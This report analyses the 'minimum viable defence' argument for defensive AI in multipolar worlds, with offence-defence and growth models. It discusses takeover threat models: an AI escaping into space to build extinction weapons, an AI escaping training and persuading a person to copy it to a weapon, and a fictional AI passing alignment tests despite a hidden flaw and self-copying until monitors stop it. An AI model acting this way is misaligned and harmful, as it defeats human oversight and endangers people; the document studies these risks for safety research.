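# Minimum viable defence: must defensive AI match the resources an attacker could mobilise?

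## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Minimum viable defence is an idea about worlds with several superintelligences (AIs far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). If several companies or states had such systems, some would presumably protect people against the others. The idea is that these protectors would have to be strong enough to beat both the enemies they can see and any weapon an enemy could still build from unmobilised resources, meaning energy, matter, computing power, money or labour that nobody has yet put to use.

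Otto Barten, who works professionally on reducing the risk of human extinction, proposed the idea in a short post titled *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*. It was online by March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been debated. Barten describes the post as a quick draft of a few hours' thought, related to a few weeks of research with others. He calls his central claim a "theorem" but gives no proof, so this report calls it the minimum viable defence requirement. One reader commented and Barten replied, but there was no further discussion under the post. Most of the evidence for or against the requirement therefore has to come from older work on its parts, such as growth models and theories of conflict, which was written for other purposes.

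### The setting

Barten assumes a multipolar world, in which several actors hold very powerful AI and none controls the rest. The word "multipolar" comes from international relations. Strictly it means more than two centres of power, according to the EA Forum's entry on polarity, but people also use it for any number above one, and two would be enough for Barten's purposes. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world, and notes that the scenario appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The term "decisive strategic advantage" also comes from Bostrom, and means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor who gains one can end the multipolar world at will.

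Defensive AI, in this argument, is intent-aligned AI that people use to stop hostile or misaligned AI. It must stay within the mandate its controllers give it. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its human controllers want, whether their aims are good or bad. A terrorist group could own one, so Barten allows for two kinds of attacker, an AI that no longer follows its controllers' intentions at all and an AI that serves a bad actor.

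Whether it can succeed depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier in a given domain at a given level of technology. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay sceptical of relying on defensive technology, argues that technologies have no necessary balance, and that the effects of a given balance depend largely on strategy and geopolitics. A narrower measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the resources a defender must spend to offset one unit of the attacker's spending. When the ratio is below one, defence is cheaper than attack.

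### What the post claims

Barten starts with the people who would control defensive AI. If developers align it with human intentions, those people will belong to some institution, perhaps a company, police force, secret service, military alliance or government. He thinks there is a good chance that they will not have their AI colonise space, because they may not support the project, it may lie outside their organisation's mandate, or some other organisational constraint may rule it out.

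They could also hold back without being timid or short-sighted. *How to make the future better*, an essay on shaping the very long run, suggests delaying widespread resource extraction and settlement in space, and restricting "offworld resource grabs" by treaty or by the decisions of leading countries. Its reasoning is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that how people allocate them could have very long-lasting effects. A government could follow that advice for good reasons and still leave space as empty as Barten fears.

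An attacker may not be restrained in this way. It might escape into space and use the resources there. Barten suggests, for example, that it could then build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth and fire it at the planet, or send a meteorite large enough to cause extinction towards the Earth. He writes that in these cases it seems impossible for a defensive AI on Earth to ward off the attack, or for anyone to recover from it. He gives no figures for the size, cost or building time of either weapon.

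The scenario has four conditions:

1. The world is multipolar, with superintelligences on offence and on defence. This could come about because nobody performed a pivotal act, a single drastic action by which the first holder of aligned superintelligence stops others from building or using a dangerous one.
2. The humans who control defensive AI do not effectively colonise space.
3. An offensive AI escapes into space.
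4. The escaped AI can mobilise enough resources there to build a decisively large weapon.

If all four conditions hold, Barten writes, it "seems to follow" that offence beats defence, possibly resulting in human extinction. The only commenter disputed the fourth condition, arguing that huge structures in space are fragile and cheap to shoot at from Earth. Barten tended to agree, and replied that the same argument works for an AI further out.

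He then generalises from the space scenario. If mobilising resources can lead to a decisive strategic advantage, he argues, then any successful defensive AI, or system of defensive AIs, must mobilise at least enough resources to defeat any weapons someone could build from the resources still unmobilised.

Some letters, which are not Barten's, make the shape of this clearer. Let R be all the resources within anyone's reach and D the part that the defenders have mobilised. If the attacker has to live off what is left, it can draw on at most R − D. The requirement is that a defence built from D beats every weapon that could come out of R − D. So the defenders need not take everything, and each thing they do take counts twice, since it strengthens the defence and leaves less for the attack. How large D must be depends on the cost-exchange ratio. If R is 100 and the ratio is one, the defenders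 need 50. If the ratio is 0.1, they need about 9, and if it is 10, about 91. (This treats the ratio as constant at every scale, which it may well not be.)

R also grows with the distance an attacker can travel, so Barten can answer an objection about nearby weapons by moving the attacker further away. The weapon the defenders have to match is hypothetical. Military planners also worry about what an enemy might build, but they usually have a particular enemy in mind, with a budget and factories. Barten's defenders have to plan against the best use anyone could make of all the resources left available.

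Barten also presents a version of the theory in which science takes the place of resources. If inventing weaponisable science and technology leads to a decisive strategic advantage, defensive AI must invent and weaponise enough of it to defend against any weaponry that could come from the science and technology still uninvented. This version is harder to work with because nobody can estimate what remains to be discovered in the way an astronomer can estimate how much metal the asteroid belt holds.

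Barten draws three possible responses from this: supporting a pause in AI development, performing a pivotal act if a superintelligence can be aligned at all, or making sure that defensive superintelligence answers to entities that intend to occupy enough "strategic space" in domains such as space colonisation and weaponisable science. The first two try to prevent the multipolar contest, while the third accepts it and tries to meet the requirement. Barten does not rank the responses, and says only that his results "might be seen" as reasons for them.

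### Where the idea comes from

The worry behind the post goes back at least to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (Barten, 2023). Barten argued that aligning a single powerful AI is not enough, because people are safe only if nobody ever builds an unaligned one. He saw three ways to secure that. One was for the first aligned AI to perform a pivotal act, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, a toy example he took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another was for governments to regulate hardware or data to limit access to advanced AI for as long as necessary. The third was for aligned superintelligences to protect humanity indefinitely against unaligned ones, which he called a positive offence/defence balance. He thought offence would probably win, and that regulation was the most likely of the three to work. On LessWrong,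 where he posts as otto.barten, he also told people who dismissed the pivotal act to come up with a plan more likely to succeed.

In a comment on the EA Forum crosspost of 24 August 2023, a reader called rileyharris questioned the claim about defence, suggesting that even one aligned AI could help to detect and prevent power-seeking ones, and so make the world a lot safer. Barten replied that this conflates preventing unaligned AI from coming into existence, which only a state could legally do, with stopping it once it exists, which again depends on the offence-defence balance.

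A commenter on the LessWrong version, writing between August 2023 and the end of May 2024, made an objection that matters more because it concerns resources. The commenter argued that an aligned AI good enough to do AI research and run industry and security forces could expand its capabilities to the technological frontier and build an industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. Any AI that arrived later would then face an insurmountable gap in resources, even if it caught up in technology. The commenter added that this would violate no state's sovereignty, although one could see it as a breach of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which governs what states may do in space, unless the international community backed it and revised the treaty.

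Barten replied that aligned AI answers to humans, and so will not build an industrial base in space until humans are ready for it. He expected them to find the prospect "dead scary" and to want to rein the AI in, and he thought that persuading the public or decision makers would take a long time, if it was possible at all. He also argued that an AI powerful enough to take over the world might still not be powerful enough to build a large industrial base in space.

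This exchange already contains most of the later argument. The commenter held that whoever mobilises space first is secure against everyone who comes after, and Barten held that the humans in charge of friendly AI may refuse to go first. If both are right, the resources remain available to somebody with fewer scruples. The later post in effect adopts the optimistic commenter's premise about resources but changes who gets to them first.

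Barten's other answer also shows that he once doubted a step his scenario needs. If an AI capable of takeover may be incapable of building heavy industry in space, then his attacker may be incapable of it too, in which case the fourth condition would fail. The later post doesn't contradict that answer, because it only says what follows *if* the attacker can build such industry, and it concerns superintelligence, which may be well beyond the minimum needed for takeover.

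The commenter's last reply, which bears on the second condition, is that AI able to expand so fast could also let one great power safely disarm another. That would undo mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first. Governments would then have to choose between making verifiable deals with their rivals to hold back and expanding rapidly themselves. If that is right, the controllers of defensive AI have a strong motive to expand, which Barten's picture of reluctant institutions leaves out, although a successful deal would put them back in the position he describes.

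Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, asked more broadly whether intent-aligned defensive AI can hold against AI capable of takeover. Their discussion of law best explains why defenders might leave resources alone. A defensive AI's human owners are liable for what it does, so in practice it cannot operate outside the law. An AI security company may have few legal options beyond its clients' own servers. An AI police force can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own state's territory. An AI army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. The attacker, meanwhile, can hack its way onto servers, hire people with stolen money and acquire resources "on earth or beyond without waiting for humanity to consent". The law also favours defenders in some ways, since they may have legitimate funds, manpower, public credibility and the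 cooperation of the authorities.

Barten and Martin also discuss a related strategy confined to Earth, in which aligned AI could occupy key economic sectors so that a hostile AI finds fewer resources and footholds. They doubt that this would be enough, because law-abiding systems cannot occupy illegal niches such as theft, and because an AI may need only a small economic footprint to take over. The second reason also counts against minimum viable defence, since denying an attacker large resources gives little protection if small ones are enough for a takeover.

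The report concludes that the balance between offence and defence remains uncertain. It rates biology as strongly offence-dominant today and cybersecurity as moderately so, finds most other domains unclear or dependent on context, and calls these ratings speculative. It adds that if defenders lose any one domain that is sufficient for an attacker to win, they lose everything. The report was written partly with AI assistance and relies on judgement, with no experiment or formal model. Seth Herd, a commenter who welcomed it, thought that defences of this kind would work against AI of roughly human ability but would only delay defeat by months to years against AI that can innovate and strategise at a truly superhuman level.

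### Why it matters

Much AI safety work aims at alignment, which means getting AI to do what its controllers want. If the requirement holds, solving alignment would not by itself make a multipolar world safe. An intent-aligned AI whose controllers want it to stay on Earth will stay there, and better alignment only makes it do so more reliably. Using the broader argument, Barten and Martin similarly conclude that an existential threat may remain in a world of many AIs even after somebody solves alignment technically.

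*The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, argues that a multipolar world with several would probably be safer for humanity, because people would be less likely to lose power. In its models, the outcome depends on how long an attacker needs to develop an attack, how long the defender needs to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind. Barten focuses on the quantity of resources instead of timing. On his account, a defender that reacts promptly could still lose if its controllers never let it gather enough resources to react with.

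AI developers already cite defence as a reason to build stronger systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026, 7 September). He had in mind securing infrastructure, protecting against rogue agents in real time and inventing new protective measures. If Barten is right, smarter models would meet only part of this need, and the people in charge of them would also have to decide how much of the world's unused resources to give them.

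## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

In *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, Barten says that successful defensive AI should mobilise "sufficient resources to win from any weaponry" that someone could build from the remaining resources. This general claim depends heavily on what "sufficient" means. It could mean enough to win, as much as the attacker could get, or enough that too little remains for a decisive weapon. His premises support only the weakest of these three very different claims.

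### Three meanings of "sufficient"

If "sufficient" means enough to win, the claim is close to true by definition, because a defence that loses to a weapon somebody can build and use isn't successful. But this leaves open how much is enough. If a few missiles launched from the ground could wreck any laser in space, defenders would meet the requirement without leaving Earth. Barten needs a further claim about how many resources defence requires to reach the conclusion in the post's title, that space colonisation might be mandatory.

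The much stronger claim that defenders must mobilise as much as the attacker could get doesn't follow. It holds only if offsetting a unit of attack takes at least a unit of defence, and the four conditions of the space scenario don't imply that. Barten never states this stronger claim, but his example relies on something like it. He says it seems impossible for defensive AI on Earth to ward off the attack, and the only reason he gives is the weapon's size.

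The remaining possibility is that defenders should take so much that nobody can build a decisive weapon from what is left. Barten's advice to align defensive AI with entities that intend to occupy "sufficient strategic space" fits this version best. The defenders would have to take the resources first, but they might never have to fight. As before, let R be all the resources within reach and D the defenders' part. If a decisive weapon takes at least W units of resources, the defenders are safe once R − D is smaller than W. If R is 100, they need a little over 40 when W is 60, but more than 95 when W is 5. The fewer resources a weapon takes, the less practical this becomes. An engineered pathogen might take only one laboratory, and defenders could not realistically occupy enough to rule that out.

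Defenders can be safe either by beating the weapon or by leaving an attacker too few resources to build it, so the minimum viable defence is whichever takes fewer resources.

The "if" clause in Barten's sentence is also too weak for the argument. He supposes only that mobilising resources *can* lead to a decisive strategic advantage. The leftover resources might not be enough for that, even if a larger quantity would be, and the defenders would then need to do nothing more. The condition has to be about the leftover resources in particular.

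### The break-even share

Let k be the cost-exchange ratio. Offsetting an attacker who spends all of R − D costs the defenders k(R − D), so they hold out if

D ≥ k(R − D).

Moving the D terms to one side gives D(1 + k) ≥ kR, and therefore

D/R ≥ k/(1 + k).

This formula gives the earlier figures of 50% for k = 1 and about 91% for k = 10. If defence takes a hundredth of the resources that attack does, k is 0.01 and the defenders need only about 1%. The required share could therefore be trivial or nearly the whole reachable universe, depending on k, and Barten doesn't give a value for k. The formula may also make the defenders' position look a little better than it is, because it implies that some share is enough for any finite k, but no share is enough against a weapon that can't be defended against.

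Each unit of resources the defenders mobilise adds 1 to their defence and, by denying that unit to the attacker, reduces the defence needed to match the attacker by k. Their margin therefore improves by 1 + k. At k = 0.01, almost the whole gain comes from the defence they build. At k = 10, the margin improves by 11 units, 10 of which come from denying the attacker the resource. So when attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, the defenders get most of the gain by occupying resources, even if they make nothing useful out of them.

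For denial, it doesn't matter much who holds the resources. If neutral parties hold 40 of the 100 units and can keep them from the attacker, the defenders need 30 units instead of 50 at k = 1. A well-guarded solar system full of ordinary mining companies would therefore be safer than an empty one, whatever the defensive AI's mandate.

A high k is also a problem for the multipolar world that Barten starts from, because a defender holding 91% of all resources has no real rivals. Suppose several powers each want to be safe against all the others combined. Each needs a share of k/(1 + k), and the shares cannot total more than 1, so with n powers k can be at most 1/(n − 1). That limit is 1 for two powers, 0.5 for three and about 0.11 for ten. If k is higher, at least one power has to rely on the goodwill of others. Barten does allow for a "system" of defensive AIs, which could pool their resources,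 but only if their controllers already trust one another.

All this assumes that k is constant, which is probably false. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* illustrates why with invented countries. Seizing half of a mountainous country takes three times the resources needed to prevent it, so k is a third. Seizing all of it takes the same resources as preventing it, because the country's small population would be spread too thin to hold everything, so k is 1. Against a country with exposed coasts, k is 2. The ratio therefore varies sixfold with the target and the aim, even though the attacker is the same.

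The ratio can also change with the scale of a conflict. In the simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), growing investment on both sides favours offence when investment is low and defence when it is high. At low levels, extra spending helps the attacker exploit points that the defender has covered less well.

The direction of that change matters because Barten answers objections by moving the attacker further out, where it can reach more resources. If the defence needed grows only with the square root of the attacker's resources, the defenders need about 9.5% of R when R is 100 and about 1% when R is 10,000. If it grows with the square (scaled so that 100 units of attack require 100 units of defence), they need about 38% when R is 100 and about 90% when R is 10,000. A constant k hides this effect because it gives the same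 share for a continent and a galaxy.

### Premises the general version leaves out

In the space scenario, Barten states as conditions that the attacker escapes and that it can mobilise enough resources for its weapon. His general version drops both and covers them with the word "could", as in weaponry that "could be constructed". To get the conclusion back, one has to assume at least the following:

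1. The attacker can reach the unmobilised resources. An AI that lives on hacked servers has no use for an asteroid until it can get machinery there.
2. It has time to turn them into weapons before the defenders catch up or the situation changes.
3. Nobody stops it while it is building.
4. The defenders have to beat it in a fight. They could instead deter it, say, or make a deal with its owner.
5. Resources that someone has mobilised stay out of the attacker's hands.

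The first three can go into the formula as a discount. Let s be the fraction of the leftover resources that an attacker could reach and convert before anyone interrupts it. The defenders then need D ≥ ks(R − D), and k matters only as part of the product ks. If k is 10 but the attacker can use just 1% of those resources, the defenders need about 9% of the total instead of 91%. Nobody has estimated s for an escaped superintelligence, and it would surely rise with time.

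The commenter on Barten's post who thought space structures were fragile was in effect making a point about both s and k. If a cheap projectile from Earth can bring down a giant laser, k is small, and if the defenders fire early, s is small too. But the commenter expected Earth's advantage to be temporary, because a Dyson swarm (a vast fleet of solar collectors around the Sun) could generate orders of magnitude more energy than anyone can on Earth.

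Barten answers that the attacker could be further out. This is logically right, because one failed example doesn't refute a conditional. Distance makes the attacker harder to interrupt, which raises s, but it also lengthens the journey out before any building starts and the journey back for whatever the attacker sends. Each step outward therefore makes the condition less likely to be met, or delays it, and the defenders can use the delay.

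The fifth premise fails in a way that favours the attacker. Somebody had already mobilised the hacked servers and stolen money in Barten and Martin's account. If the attacker could take over a tenth of what the defenders hold, the break-even share at k = 1 would rise from 50% to about 56%. So a defender who mobilises a great deal and guards it badly may be adding to the attacker's resources.

### Does a defence have to beat every weapon?

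Under Barten's worst-case wording, the defence must win against "any" weaponry that someone could build, however unlikely it is that anyone would find the design or get it to work. Taken literally, this standard may be impossible for a real defence to meet.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses a gentler one. He works on security and technology at Georgetown University, and he models a cyber defence made of several layers, all of which an intruder has to get through. If each layer fails with probability p and there are n layers, a single attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. The probability L that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is then

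L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

L never reaches zero, however many layers there are, so every such defence fails by Barten's standard. Lohn instead asks what it takes to keep L at one in a thousand. Against five attempts, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time are enough. When L is small, N is roughly L/pⁿ, so the number of attempts the defence can withstand grows exponentially with the number of layers. By that formula, a millionfold increase in attempts requires only about 16 more such layers. If each layer and each attempt takes a roughly constant amount of resources, k falls steeply as the attack grows, which is another reason to distrust a fixed k.

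Even a small probability of defeat is serious when defeat means extinction and the defence has to last for as long as there are people. A risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. If the yearly risk also shrinks by 1% each year, the total stays below 10%, however long the period. So it is coherent to tolerate a small risk, but the risk has to be small over the whole future, which requires a defence that keeps improving.

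A better argument for Barten's wording is that attackers choose their weapons. It makes sense to discount improbable events when defending against an earthquake or a natural epidemic, but a superintelligent attacker would search for precisely the weapon the defence does not cover. If it found one, it would not matter that the weapon had looked unlikely beforehand. It is still uncertain whether such a weapon exists, whether the attacker can find it, and whether the attacker can know beforehand that the defence will fail. These uncertainties matter, because a defence that leaves open only a few weapons nobody is likely to find has not failed in any useful sense. But they are much less reassuring than the odds of a random disaster would be.

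### When one domain is enough

Alongside the minimum viable defence requirement, Barten and Martin warn that losing any one sufficient domain means losing everything. They call this the single domain theorem and present it as a limit on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which defenders stack several imperfect measures so that each covers gaps in the others.

Again, this is nearly true by definition, since a domain only counts if winning it is enough for a takeover. The argument therefore depends on whether such domains exist. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI escapes from its training environment, convinces a person to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. To get that far, it has to beat containment, human judgement, computer security and the safeguards on the weapon. A defender only has to stop it at one of these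 points, so the example looks more like four domains that the attacker must win in turn than a single decisive one.

Barten and Martin think that synthesising an incredibly deadly bioweapon might plausibly be enough by itself. But even if an attacker succeeds in making one, later defences can still contain it. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, mentions a scheme that divides protection against extinction into preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding early so that it doesn't go global, and making sure that some people survive if it does. A pathogen made despite the screening of DNA orders would still have to spread faster than surveillance and vaccines could stop it, and then reach isolated populations. Later defences would have much less chance of working against Barten's wide-beam laser, because there may be no early stage to respond to once it fires.

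Barten and Martin also describe a fictional case in which containment works. A logistics AI passes its alignment tests despite a hidden flaw and begins to copy itself into neighbouring systems. Security software detects odd encrypted traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual computing use, and people cut the system off in time. Because the case is fictional, it is no evidence that layered defences would work, but it does show that they don't expect defenders to lose overall whenever they lose in one domain.

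Domains can interact to the defenders' disadvantage as well. Attackers can use stolen money to pay for laboratory work, and control of a network to hide an outbreak from the people watching for one. The Course Correct describes a country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. Another neighbour has a stockpile of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive project makes the worst attack more attractive.

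Suppose, though, that several domains really are each sufficient for takeover, and each has its own cost-exchange ratio, k. Under the minimum viable defence requirement, defenders must beat whatever an attacker could build from the remaining resources, and by the single domain theorem, one loss is fatal. So D must be at least k(R − D) for every domain's k, and therefore for the largest. Take nine domains with k = 0.01 and one with k = 10. The attacker will put everything into the tenth domain, so the defenders need 91% of all resources, however good their defences are in the other nine. Using the average k, which is about 1, would wrongly suggest that they need only half.

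The worst domain sets only a lower limit on the resources defenders need. That limit is enough only if they can wait to see where the attack is coming and then move everything there. If they must commit resources to each domain in advance and can't reuse them elsewhere, as a vaccine factory can't be used against a laser, they have to defend every domain at once and the ratios add up. Ten domains at k = 0.1 then require as much as a single domain at k = 1, so defenders need 50% of total resources instead of 9%.

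Game theorists have studied this problem without AI in mind. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, its payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and in equilibrium it sometimes surrenders without any effort. The model assumes that each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the spending there, which is a usual assumption for contests with an element of luck.

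Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, took luck out, so that whoever commits more force to a target wins it, and they added redundancy. Some of their networks fall if a single target falls, while others survive as long as one target does. The defender must save every network. They measure the defender's strength as

α = v_D / (v_A × E),

where v_D is the value of a successful defence to the defender, v_A is the value of a breach to the attacker, and E is the defender's exposure. Every target that must not fall adds 1 to E. A redundant network of n targets adds only 1/n. If α is 1 or more, the attacker stays at home with probability 1 − 1/α. If α is below 1, the defender gives up the whole system without a fight with probability 1 − α.

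With equal stakes and five targets that must all hold, α is 0.2 and the defender gives up 80% of the time. With five networks of ten redundant targets each, E is 0.5, α is 2, and the attacker does not attack half the time. Differences in cost enter the model as changes in the stakes, so k multiplies E, and five vulnerable targets at k = 0.2 are equivalent to one at k = 1. The ten-domain example uses the same calculation. Defenders can respond by making each domain redundant, which may be easier than improving k.

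In these equilibria the attacker strikes one network at random, because the defender also randomises and so has no known weak point. Kovenock and Roberson report an experiment on a single network that fails if any one target falls, in which attackers hit one random target more than 80% of the time. If defenders can hide or shuffle their resources quickly enough, an attacker can't just pick the defenders' worst domain. This only partly applies to Barten's problem, because both sides in the model can acquire as much force as they think worthwhile. Humanity presumably values its survival more than any attacker values killing everyone, which would make α large, but defenders can still use only the resources they have mobilised.

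Layers can also hold against attackers who learn. In another version of Lohn's model, attackers can break each layer after enough attempts, and it then stays broken for the rest of their campaign. Each attempt risks detection, which lets the defender repair everything. With 15 layers that take about 20 attempts each to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate cuts this to about one in a hundred million.

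These results depend on the layers failing independently. OscarD points out that alarms, cameras and digital locks on a single power supply all fail together, and that no number of consumer-grade firewalls will stop a state with access to unknown software flaws. Chris Leong, a commenter on that essay, compares stacking such weak layers to lining up six children in front of a tank. Lohn's first model can represent such an attacker by making each layer fail 99% of the time, in which case holding off five attempts takes about 850 layers instead of ten. OscarD would rather have one very strong layer than many weak ones against a superintelligence, but admits that strong layers are hard to obtain.

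## Can a larger share of resources give an attacker a decisive advantage?

The minimum viable defence requirement applies only if mobilising resources can lead to a decisive strategic advantage, and Barten doesn't argue that it can. The most developed case for something close to this claim is *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing almost all of the world's output. If so, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the analysis speculative, and he doesn't address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

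### How a lead could widen

Ordinary growth doesn't change the relative sizes of economies. If American output is eight times British output and both double every 30 years, the ratio will still be eight in a century. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate both cognitive and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. The growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger. He adds that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

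His charts use a hyperbolic formula,

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − gY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and g is a growth constant, unrelated to the cost-exchange ratio k. Under this formula an economy's growth rate at any moment is g times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output, the rest of the world has 40, and they neither trade nor copy each other. The leader's output goes to infinity at time 1/(60g). Halfway there, the leader has 120 and the others 60, so its share has risen from 60% to 67%. Nine tenths of the way there, it has 600 against 100, or 86%. By 99% of the way, it has 6,000 against about 118, or 98%.

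No real economy becomes infinite, so the formula must break down at some point, but Davidson's argument requires only a period of very fast growth. At today's growth rate of 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the gap stays at 14 years. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. Davidson finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

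### What the objections leave standing

Countries that trade with each other grow at a rate closer to that of one large economy. The US produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks AI could take the US that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If AI raised the ratio of American output to everyone else's by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US would have about 72%. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at only 8%. He also says that the US and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But the shares he lists for them add up to just 50.5%, so losing any one ally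 would end the majority.

A majority doesn't make a country self-sufficient. Making chips, for example, takes many steps in many countries, and a US that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already knows. Davidson replies that this setback would be temporary. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its majority, and an economy that doubled every year or every week would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. This reply works if the leader and the others lose about the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 of the world's 100 units of output falls to a third while the others fall only to a half, each side ends up with 20 units and the leader has lost its majority.

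Davidson worries more about rivals copying the leader. Countries that are behind can imitate technology the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the US in the twentieth century. Rivals can take apart robots and chips, and train their own AI on the answers of AI they have paid to use. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad, because AI is worth more when it can direct factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI might tell German workers how to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

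To stop this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson thinks blocking them would take a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power in a coup, or by the US and its allies against authoritarian states. He is unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

Any winning coalition can also split. If 100 people each hold an equal share of the economy, 51 of them can band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a national government could prevent this. The risk of such splits is one more reason why a system of defensive AIs under different owners needs trust among those owners.

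These conditions do not favour Barten's attacker. An escaped AI or a terrorist group starts with far less than half of the world's output, and under the formula the larger economy pulls ahead. On Earth, hyperbolic growth would therefore help the defenders, provided they trade with each other and use AI to grow. The attacker that best fits Davidson's model is a hostile great power that leads in AI.

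### Could a small actor outgrow everyone else?

A smaller actor could still win if its g were high enough, that is, if it grew sufficiently faster than others would at the same size. An actor with 5% of world output would need a g more than 19 times that of the other 95% to pull away first.

Davidson considers how a single company might do this. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's quality-adjusted cognitive labour. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. He estimates the existing stock at about $400 trillion, and generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months. If its capital could copy itself every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine doublings.

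Davidson would bet against this, because he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. The government would also have strong security reasons to intervene. Davidson became less confident in a later edit. He now thinks growth should be counted from the end of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software, and that much faster doubling is more plausible by then.

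In an online discussion of the analysis, one critic went further and argued that even a small state could outgrow the rest of the world with a long enough head start. The critic thought years would definitely be enough and months might be, because people leak, spy and reverse-engineer at human speed. If the leader advances at 100 times today's pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a product is probably obsolete before a copy reaches the market. Fewer secrets would also leak once AIs did the research and no employees knew the details.

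Davidson answered that other countries would also have AI, either their own or the leader's, and that AI should speed up copying about as much as inventing. Companies such as ASML might also refuse to cooperate without a large share of the gains. He agreed that a small leader could win if it gained more than half of the useful physical capital before the others' AI caught up. They disagree mainly about how good everyone else's AI would be in those months and how fast machines could multiply.

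The critic's claim also depends on nobody attacking the small state or blockading it effectively. A recognised country might be left in peace for six months, but an escaped AI that every government is hunting probably would not be, unless it had gone somewhere they couldn't reach.

### Taking what nobody owns

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson estimates that a country harnessing all of the Sun's energy could increase its output by a factor of a billion, if raw materials didn't run short. Even a temporary lead might let the country claim the solar system, and it would then control more than 99.9% of the resources there.

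Whether expanding into space would widen a country's lead depends on how countries divide up space. If each takes resources in proportion to its existing strength, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the solar system. If whoever arrives first can keep the others out, 60% on Earth might become more than 90% in space. Davidson doesn't try to settle which is more likely, but he points out that even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of output would normally lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. If it claimed 90% of the solar system before then, it would keep that share.

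Davidson assumes that the rivals want space too. In Barten's scenario the defenders stay on Earth, so the attacker could expand into space without a winner-takes-all contest. If it harnessed 1% of the Sun's output, it would have at least ten million times the energy that Earth receives from sunlight, and its tiny starting share would hardly matter. This supports Barten's "if" clause much better than growth on Earth does, although the attacker must still get into space, build there and avoid interruption.

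Even then, the attacker has to turn energy into power over other people. A country with 99% of world output could still hesitate to coerce a poor one that might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### When small forces beat rich societies

Whether an attacker can win with few resources is partly a historical question. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases in which a small force quickly conquered or controlled large regions.

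Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost the city in a revolt, gathered local allies and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed its emperor and ruled through him and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. By 1513 he had largely carried out a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean.

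Kokotajlo thinks that better technology explains part of this, but doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the invaders were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of such conquests and their victims didn't. An AI might likewise take over with only somewhat better technology and judgement than its opponents. He stresses that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

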